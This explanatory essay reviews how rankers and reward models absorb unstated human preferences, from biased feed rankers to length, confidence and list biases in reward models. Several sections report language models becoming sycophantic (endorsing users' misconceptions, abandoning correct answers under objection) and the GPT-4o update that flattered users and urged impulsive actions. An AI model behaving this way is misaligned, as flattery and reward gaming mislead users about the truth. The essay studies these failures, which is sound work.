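A ranker can show a bias that is undetectable in the choices it learned from, partly because it averages over them. A person's choice of film depends on many things that nobody recorded, and this noise can hide a small difference between groups. The ranker's predictions depend only on recorded features, so most of the noise disappears. Agan and colleagues simulated clicks in which own-group items had a click rate one percentage point higher. With 500 items, a test on the clicks gave an average p-value of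 0.122, and a test on a model's predictions gave 0.015. Sorting adds to the effect, because if the predicted chances of neighbouring films are only 0.2 points apart, a bonus of half a point lifts a film by two or three places.

However, the averaging also makes chance differences look significant. In the simulation, the predictions have the same average gap between the groups as the clicks, but only about a fifth of the spread. If the true difference were zero, the two groups' clicks would still differ slightly by chance. The model would learn that difference, and it would be statistically significant in the predictions about 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Testing the ranker on new participants doesn't fix this, because the ranker applies the same learned weights to them. The second experiment therefore shows that a ranker can noticeably favour a group after learning from choices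 with no detectable bias. It doesn't show that those 753 men were biased, and it provides no evidence that hurrying made their choices more biased.

A third experiment measured how such a ranker affects people's choices. Agan and colleagues recruited 757 white men, rushed all of them, and showed some the films in random order and others in an order set by a ranker trained on rushed choices from the second experiment. Participants who saw the random order preferred their own group by 0.8 points, which was again not significant. With the ranker's order, which placed own-group films about 8 slots higher, the preference was 4.3 points, presumably because people start at the top and stop early. If a platform retrained its ranker on these choices, the ranker would learn a preference that its own ordering had mostly created.

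In a 2025 trial registration with the same main title, Agan and three other investigators planned a larger version with 3,200 white men. Rushed participants get five minutes in one half of the study and one minute in the other, because the investigators did not know how little time makes people choose automatically. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results, so the evidence that hurry makes choices more biased still comes from the first experiment.

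### Two rankers on Facebook

Agan and colleagues also compared two of Facebook's ranking algorithms. News Feed orders posts, mostly from people and groups the user already knows, and People You May Know suggests new friends. The 300 users surveyed reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If hasty choices are more biased, News Feed should favour the user's own group more than People You May Know does.

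For the American audit, 662 users shared their screens in a video call while staff noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who had posted. The users rated these people's posts from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts with equal ratings, those by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 positions higher in the feed. Posts rated one standard deviation higher appeared 1.69 positions higher. The ratings hardly favoured either group, with 25.1% of own-race posts and 24.9% of other posts in the most-wanted quarter.

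Of these participants, 436 also went through their first 60 friend suggestions. Candidates of the user's own race ranked 0.24 slots lower than others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In India, where the audit compared Hindus and Muslims, the results from 200 users were similar. Among posts with equal ratings, those from the user's own group ranked 1.11 slots higher in News Feed. The gap in friend suggestions was about a fifth of a slot, though the sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.84.

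One objection is that participants may have adjusted their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. If they secretly preferred posts by people of their own race, News Feed was giving them what they wanted. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked had guessed it. They also say that hiding a preference would have required keeping a running tally over 60 posts, but participants could have hidden it by rating each out-group post slightly higher. Finally, they argue that such adjustments should have affected the friend suggestions too. But for those, staff asked how *familiar* each candidate was, which people have much less reason to misreport.

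Because of the familiarity question, the two audits also adjusted for different things. This probably matters little, because the contrast appears even without adjustment. In News Feed, the average position was 28.8 for own-group posts and 30.0 for other posts, while for friend suggestions it was 30.4 for own-group and 30.3 for others.

Other differences between the two systems are harder to rule out. News Feed can use a history of contact between two friends, which strangers do not have. If people's closest friends tend to share their race, a ranker that favours close friends will favour that race, even if users chose those friends carefully. Agan and colleagues found that the gap remained after they excluded family members, but closeness among other friends could still contribute. Nobody outside Facebook can see which behaviour each ranker learned from.

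They also looked for the feedback effect from the third film experiment. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts that participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts that a subgroup of participants had reacted to or commented on. The last figure is less striking given that own-group posts were 60% of all the posts by people that the audit recorded.

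The audits give good evidence that News Feed favoured users' own groups by more than their ratings would justify, but much weaker evidence that haste was the cause.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) more directly compared what a ranker chose with what users said they wanted. Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the ranker would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

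Overall, users liked the ranker's choices slightly more than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the most recent political tweets. The ranker's political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. For most content, users rated the ranker's choices no worse than the chronological feed, so the clearest conflict between engagement and users' stated wishes was in politics.

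Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking each user's ten highest-rated tweets from the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the ranker's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds.

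Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ratings showed little preference for the user's own group and the feed showed more. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as automatically. If so, a ranker would learn that preference from ratings as it does from clicks. The pool of tweets was small, though, and half of it had been selected for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets, the feed became much less hostile without including a larger share of tweets from the reader's own side.

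Feelings reported right after reading a tweet may not last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exposure by altering what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, with changes such as promoting constructive posts or adding news. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, and time on Facebook fell by 0.37. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The experiment replaced criteria hidden in users' clicks with criteria that researchers had chosen, and none of the five feeds ranked posts by what the user had asked for.

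### Ranking by survey answers

A platform cannot ask every user about every post, so Agan and colleagues propose that it survey a small sample and train a model to predict where clicks and stated wishes differ. Suppose people click on 30% of videos about celebrity quarrels and 30% of cooking videos, but say they wanted to see only 10% of the first kind and 30% of the second. The platform could then subtract 20 percentage points from the predicted value of every quarrel video, even for users who never answered a survey. It could also reduce a racial bias without recording anyone's race. A ranker without that information can only have learned the bias through proxies, and the correction can use those proxies too.

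Without a survey, a platform could compare behaviours that involve different amounts of thought. TikTok's formula, as the New York Times described it in 2021, combined predicted likes, comments and playing time, and people think less about letting a video play than about commenting. But suppose the preference for one's own group is 6 points in playing time and 4 points in comments. In a fully deliberate choice it might be 2 points, zero, or still 4. The platform has no records of fully deliberate choices, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it would need an explicit psychological model to extrapolate to them. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest a more active role for algorithms, as "thought partners" that help people reach a considered choice.

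Platforms have begun to use surveys in ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers of short videos how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta trained a small model on the survey answers, using the main ranker's existing predictions as inputs, and this raised the figure to 63.2%. The model's score gives a modest boost to videos that viewers are likely to call a good match. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

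*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a similar change at another short-video platform. The change ran for seven days on 5.1% of the main traffic, and both watch time and time spent in the app went up.

These results suggest that the engagement signals missed something viewers could easily report. They don't show what a platform would do if better survey answers came with less viewing, because here the two rose together. Meta's question is also narrow. The owner of the smart pantry might well agree that Doritos matched their interests and still wish the pantry had ordered fewer.

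Asking people what they expect to like before they choose might better capture their considered preferences. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that when users of the film site MovieLens guessed how they would rate a film, their guesses predicted their later ratings better than all the site's machine signals combined. Adding the guesses to those signals cut the prediction error by a quarter. But users ignored most of the prompts, so a ranker that relied on these guesses would have them only where users had answered.

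## What reward models learn from human comparisons

Unlike most social media platforms, chatbot developers ask people directly which of two answers is better. They usually want helpful, honest and harmless answers, and they write their instructions to raters around those aims. HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, takes its name from "helpful" and "harmless". Such instructions leave open how long an answer should be, whether it should be a list, how sure it should sound, and how far it should go along with a user who is mistaken. Raters decide these points for themselves, and since 2023 researchers have found that reward models learn preferences on all of them.

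### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used each reward model to train a small language model. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. The Stack Exchange dataset ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers and was instructed to make one unhelpful, so the labels contain no direct human judgment. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

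| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer length before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, and always choosing the longer one would have matched their choices 55.7% of the time. The reward model had the full text of the answers but matched the raters only 61.5% of the time, and its scores closely tracked length. The language model then more than doubled the length of its answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, nearly all of the improvement in reward on WebGPT disappeared.

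Length seems to have dominated because it was easy to learn. For most training pairs, the reward models gave the two answers nearly equal scores. When the scores clearly differed, the models mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that choice was badly wrong.

A preference for length is not necessarily a mistake, because longer answers often contain more information. Singhal and colleagues tried to remove this preference by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the new language model gave shorter answers, which beat the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted raters' choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely fell.

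They also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a formula based only on length. The model trained with this formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons, while the model trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. Other language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain these results, though, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time.

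### Confidence and agreement

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and a second group to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

They then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in authoritative answers and reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less. A rater who makes this mistake is trying to judge accuracy, a stated criterion, but rewards confidence without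 meaning to.

Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated (0.68), but this may be because good answers sound more assured. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The comparison can't show much more than that, because the models also differ in other ways.

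Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, using a language model to describe how the answers in each pair differed. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose the answer that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. The effect was modest, as no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

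Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained its chatbot Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsement, because the plain correction gave no explanation, while the persuasive answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

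Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves and were not allowed to look anything up, so when they preferred a response that endorsed a misconception, it had probably fooled them rather than flattered them. Better-informed raters would be a more natural remedy for this than raters who are less susceptible to flattery.

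Using this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Chatbots sometimes repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even when they know the real author. This became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but less common when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began.

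### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

More recent reward models still respond to such features, and people don't share some of their preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add one feature at a time and compared the choices of four reward models with those of human judges. In a sample of the models' training data, when only one of two answers was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the list higher in 89.5% of test pairs, and the majority of human judges disagreed with the models in only about 15% of cases.

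Jargon had a much smaller advantage in the training data, winning 54.4% of the time. Yet for both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the test pairs. Across the five features in the study, which also included length and sycophancy, the average correlation between a feature and the choices was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The preference for lists therefore looks like a real criterion that the reward models learned from the raters, while much of the preference for jargon and vagueness looks like model error. This isn't certain, because the judges in the test were not the raters who produced the training data.

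For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with such judges could make sycophancy worse.

Length and confidence are also hard to separate in practice. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) penalised length during training. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

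### How a small tilt grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a large change in a model's behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and classify each answer by whether it agrees with the user or corrects them.

1. **From comparisons to reward.** Take a pair with one agreeing answer and one correction, and let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. To reproduce that probability, a Bradley–Terry reward model must set the difference between the two scores to the log odds of that choice. Let B be the average of these log odds over all such pairs. If the model fits the raters' choices exactly, B is also the gap between the average reward of agreeing answers and that of corrections. If it fits only roughly, B has to be large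 enough to outweigh the error.

2. **From reward to a new model.** Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, an ideally trained model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr) / Z. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is 1 divided by the penalty strength. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

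3. **From the new model to more agreement.** The share of agreeing answers then changes by

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's own answers, is positive if agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than corrections. Agreement increases exactly when

Cov(A, e^(βr)) > 0

When training is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition becomes Cov(A, r) > 0. This holds whenever agreeing answers have the higher average reward (B > 0).

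Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time. The log odds of raters choosing agreement are 0.2, so agreeing answers score 0.2 if corrections score 0. With a penalty strength of 0.1, β is 10, and e^(βr) is about 7.4 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. Z is 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.28. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.4 − 1) = 1.02, so agreement rises by 1.02 / 2.28 = 0.45, from 20% to 65%. With a penalty strength of 1, agreement would rise only to 23%.

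By the same arithmetic, if the raters had chosen the correction 55% of the time, agreement would have fallen from 20% to about 3%. The starting point also matters, because this kind of training can only reweight answers that the model already gives. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7%, not 65%.

Averages can mislead when training is strong. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers are tactful, and raters choose each of these over the correction 60% of the time. The tenth is fawning, and raters choose it only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 6.91, or about −0.33. Very weak training, with a penalty strength of 10, would slightly reduce agreement, from 20% to 19.8%. Much stronger training, with a penalty strength of 0.1, would raise agreement to 93%, because the model would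 stop giving the fawning answer and give the tactful ones far more often.

To test how often public reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion, or an objection to the model's answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled N answers and kept the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

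This supports the later steps of the argument, from a reward gap to a change in behaviour. It doesn't test the first step, because nobody collected human comparisons for these prompts. Some of the gaps could be reward model errors, like the higher scores for jargon. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the ideal solution, neither of which a developer has.

### Whether raters favour agreement

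The argument depends on raters tending to favor answers that agree with the user when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in three datasets. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers on an open website. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries choose among four answers.

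A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. It matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
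|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears when the user is right, and it is not a flaw in those cases. When the user is wrong or the matter is open, the datasets differ. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims, and HH-RLHF's raters favoured it slightly. Community Alignment's annotators tended to disfavour it, and disfavoured validation of users' unsupported claims about themselves even more (−7.7). The claim that raters like flattery and models learn it from them is therefore too simple.

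The difference may come from who judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, because those people may hold the mistaken belief that a good answer would correct. Chatbot Arena's result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so a fair test would have the person who asked and a stranger judge the same answers.

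The comparisons could contribute to sycophancy even where raters' preferences are reasonable. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, including agreement with users who are wrong. The preference for agreement need not be large either. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, more than the 55% in the worked example. The 59% figure covers all claims, though, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the three datasets.

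### Sycophancy from earlier training

Language models go through two stages of training before human comparisons affect them directly. They learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text during pretraining, then to imitate example answers during supervised fine-tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each stage in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

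After fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One test measures how readily a model validates people who ask for advice, avoids direct guidance and accepts their framing. On this test, SmolLM3 scored 41% after pretraining, 77% after fine-tuning and 74% after preference training. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions increased most in an even later stage, when it was trained on tasks with checkable answers.

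This is strong evidence against treating preference training as the only cause, but it doesn't rule out a role for human preferences. Other companies' chatbots wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those chatbots had been through preference training, so the models could have picked up raters' habits from those examples. The three models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They were also trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so they are a poor test of what happens when a developer optimizes heavily against one. In all three, the preferred answers in the comparisons scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

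Earlier studies disagreed about whether pretraining alone makes a model sycophantic. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to measurement. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how far the user's claim shifts the odds and how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. A claim that shifts the log odds by 1.5 toward a wrong answer will change the model's answer if the right answer led by 1, but not if it led by 2. Later training makes models favor their answers more strongly, which can hide how much a claim still shifts the odds.

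Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, measuring separately how far each moved toward an answer that someone named in the prompt and how much the source mattered. All the models fresh from pretraining moved toward the named answer, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They presumably learned this from predicting text, since text often goes on to treat what an expert says as true. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found one model was sensitive to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

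The tendency to give way when a user objects has a different origin. When a user objected without giving a reason or another answer, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every version with later training gave them up more often. When the objection named another answer, most of the later versions dropped answers they were confident in about as readily as ones they were unsure of. If they had been weighing the objection as evidence, they would have been less likely to drop the answers they were more confident in.

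Pretraining and human comparisons can both contribute to sycophancy. According to Shapira and colleagues' formula, preference training can amplify sycophancy most when the starting model already gives both agreeing and correcting answers. Pretraining and fine-tuning determine how often it gives each. Sycophancy can also come from other sources. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that automated judges encourage it if their grading instructions define a value such as supportiveness as validating the user. They also found that placing a short user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, with no further training.

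### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product had several of these causes. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

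OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The sycophantic GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

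This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. If the assessment is right, sycophancy grew because the company changed the balance between reward signals, even though the main signal discouraged sycophancy. The Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, also explicitly discouraged it. The people pressing the buttons had no such guideline and, like users of a social media feed, were hardly acting as raters.

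Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, and users who reward agreement with a thumbs-up will also reward it in a trial. Some of OpenAI's own expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no measurements to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

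By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user trials look good.

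## Comparing what evaluators say with how they decide

A direct way to look for an unstated criterion is to ask evaluators what they weigh, estimate their weights from their decisions, and compare the two. This requires prepared cases and some of the evaluators' time.

1. Each evaluator first says in their own words what they look for, then divides 100 points among all the attributes in the files. The open question has to come first, because a list that includes the university reminds people of universities.
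2. The evaluators judge cases in which the attributes vary independently. At the invented firm, they would see all eight kinds of applicant equally often, whatever the mix among real applicants.
3. Some cases come up twice, far enough apart that nobody remembers them. The repeats measure how consistent each evaluator is.
4. Afterwards, the evaluators divide 100 points again, this time to describe the decisions they have just made.
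5. An analyst fits a model to each evaluator's decisions, leaving out some of the cases.
6. The analyst predicts the left-out decisions twice, once from the stated weights and once from the fitted ones.

The first set of points mostly describes what an evaluator thinks should count, and the second describes what they think did count. An evaluator who has just promised equal weights may try to keep that promise, so a random half of the evaluators could skip the first round.

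A fair comparison tests fitted weights on choices that weren't used to fit them. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024), 239 people chose among three hypothetical homes 14 times, then did the same with new homes a day or two later. Weights fitted to one session predicted about 93% of that session's choices, while the weights people stated predicted about 83%. On the other session's choices, the fitted weights predicted about 83% and the stated weights about 81%, so most of the fitted weights' apparent advantage came from testing them on the choices they were fitted to.

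### Policy capturing and the lens model

*Policy capturing* means fitting a statistical model to one person's judgments to recover the weights that person uses. The method grew out of work on clinical psychologists in the 1950s. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) gives a short account of it. If the judgments are ratings, the model is usually a linear regression on the attributes, which psychologists call *cues*. Yes-or-no decisions can be modeled with a logistic regression, like the one for the recruiters. Both models split a judgment into a part that follows from the cues and a remainder that doesn't.

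The *lens model*, named after a theory of perception by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, adds the outcome that the person is trying to judge. Suppose a recruiter rates applicants from 1 to 10, and the firm later measures how well all of them perform. Then

r_a ≈ G × R_e × R_s

- r_a, or *achievement*, is the correlation between the recruiter's ratings and performance.
- R_e is the predictability of performance, meaning the correlation between performance and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
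- R_s is the recruiter's consistency, meaning the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts them.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the recruiter weighs the cues in the same proportions as the best prediction of performance does.

Suppose that performance depends equally on the test and experience and not at all on the university, while the recruiter gives the three attributes weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 1.2 respectively. If the attributes vary independently and by the same amount, G is 0.82. With a predictability of 0.6 and a consistency of 0.7, achievement is 0.82 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34. If the recruiter ignored the university, G would rise to 0.98 and achievement to 0.41. If she kept her preference but applied her weights with perfect consistency, achievement would rise to 0.49. In this example inconsistency lowers achievement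 more than the unstated criterion does, which is one reason a model that imitates the recruiter can outperform her and still copy her preference.

A consistency of 0.7 would be high for a real evaluator. In one study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 managers at an insurance company judged 200 job applicants, each with 66 recorded cues. The managers' consistency on held-out cases ranged from 0.45 to 0.70.

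The same equation describes agreement between two people as r_a ≈ G × R_s1 × R_s2, where G now compares their policies. If two recruiters had identical policies and a consistency of 0.7 each, their judgments would correlate at only 0.49, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they have different criteria.

The full equation has a second term, for anything the two sets of judgments share beyond the weighted cues. Doherty and colleagues leave it out because it is usually small, but it is useful for finding unstated criteria. If two recruiters both respond to something that nobody recorded, such as the layout of the résumé, the parts of their ratings that the weighted cues don't explain will correlate. The repeated cases offer a similar check, because a recruiter who gives the same file similar ratings both times, but whose ratings the model predicts poorly, is responding to something the model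 lacks.

### The recruiters' weights

At the invented firm, the recruiters say they weigh the test (T) and experience (E) equally and do not mention the university (P). Given enough decisions on files in which T, E and P vary independently, the regression produces weights that differ from the recruiters' account.

| | Test (T) | Experience (E) | Favoured university (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated share of the decision | 50% | 50% | 0% |
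| Fitted weight | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Fitted share | 41% | 27% | 32% |

The test needs many decisions to estimate the weights precisely. With 100 decisions from one recruiter, the 95% interval for the weight on the university would run from roughly 0.3 to 2.1. That is enough to tell that the university matters to her, but not whether it matters more than experience. Firms can pool several recruiters' decisions to get a tighter estimate of their average weight.

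Predictions on held-out files differ less than the weights do. The recruiters' account implies that applicants who meet both criteria have the best chance of an interview. A model that predicts an interview only for those applicants is right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the fitted model. No model could do better than 70%, because the decisions are partly random. The recruiters would repeat their own decision on an identical file only about 60% of the time. A firm that looked only at prediction accuracy could easily conclude that the recruiters' account was nearly complete.

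The results change if the analyst leaves the university out of the regression. The table below assumes that the data are unlimited and that half of the applicants attended a favoured university.

| What the analyst does | Weight on T | Weight on E | Weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all three attributes | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Omits P, which is unrelated to T | 1.39 | 0.93 | none |
| Omits P, which 80% of those with T have, and 20% of those without | 2.12 | 0.95 | none |

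When the university is unrelated to the test, omitting it shrinks the other two weights slightly. Its effect then looks like randomness, and more randomness means smaller weights in a logistic regression. Omitting it is more misleading when most people who do well on the test also attended a favoured university, because the test's weight then includes much of the university's effect. The analyst would report that the recruiters care more about the test than they admit, when the influence the recruiters failed to mention was the university.

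Including the university solves this only if enough applicants have one attribute without the other. If the two coincide for 95% of applicants, only one file in twenty helps to tell them apart, and the uncertainty in the university's weight is roughly twice what it would be if the two varied independently. Real hiring records often have this problem, so the test uses prepared files. But unusual combinations in prepared files may make recruiters think harder than usual.

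The recorded attributes must also be free of the evaluators' preferences. If recruiters grade the work samples themselves and are more generous to graduates of the favoured universities, T already includes part of that preference, and the regression will count it as weight given to the test. Someone who cannot see which university a candidate attended should do the grading.

### How well people know their own weights

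In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In their best-known study, 52 passersby picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by naming causes that seem plausible, much as an outsider would.

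They also described an experiment in which women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects for ratings of her intelligence, but −0.31 for ratings of how much they liked her. People who had never seen the file, and only guessed how such details would affect the ratings, were about as accurate as the readers in both cases.

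Research on policy capturing found similar results. Doherty and colleagues report an unpublished comparison from a 1978 study in which 42 university teachers assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues. For all 40 teachers who also stated their weights, weights fitted to their decisions predicted held-out salaries better than the stated ones did. Yet people may recognise a policy they cannot describe. In another study, seven of 11 accounting students correctly picked out their own fitted weights from a table of 40 students' weights.

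*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review selective and argues that their participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics test whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, whereas introspection concerns the process itself. Even if this is right, the problem remains for anyone checking training data, because a model trained on the passersby's choices would learn to favour the right-hand side of the table, whether or not position was part of the process they were aware of.

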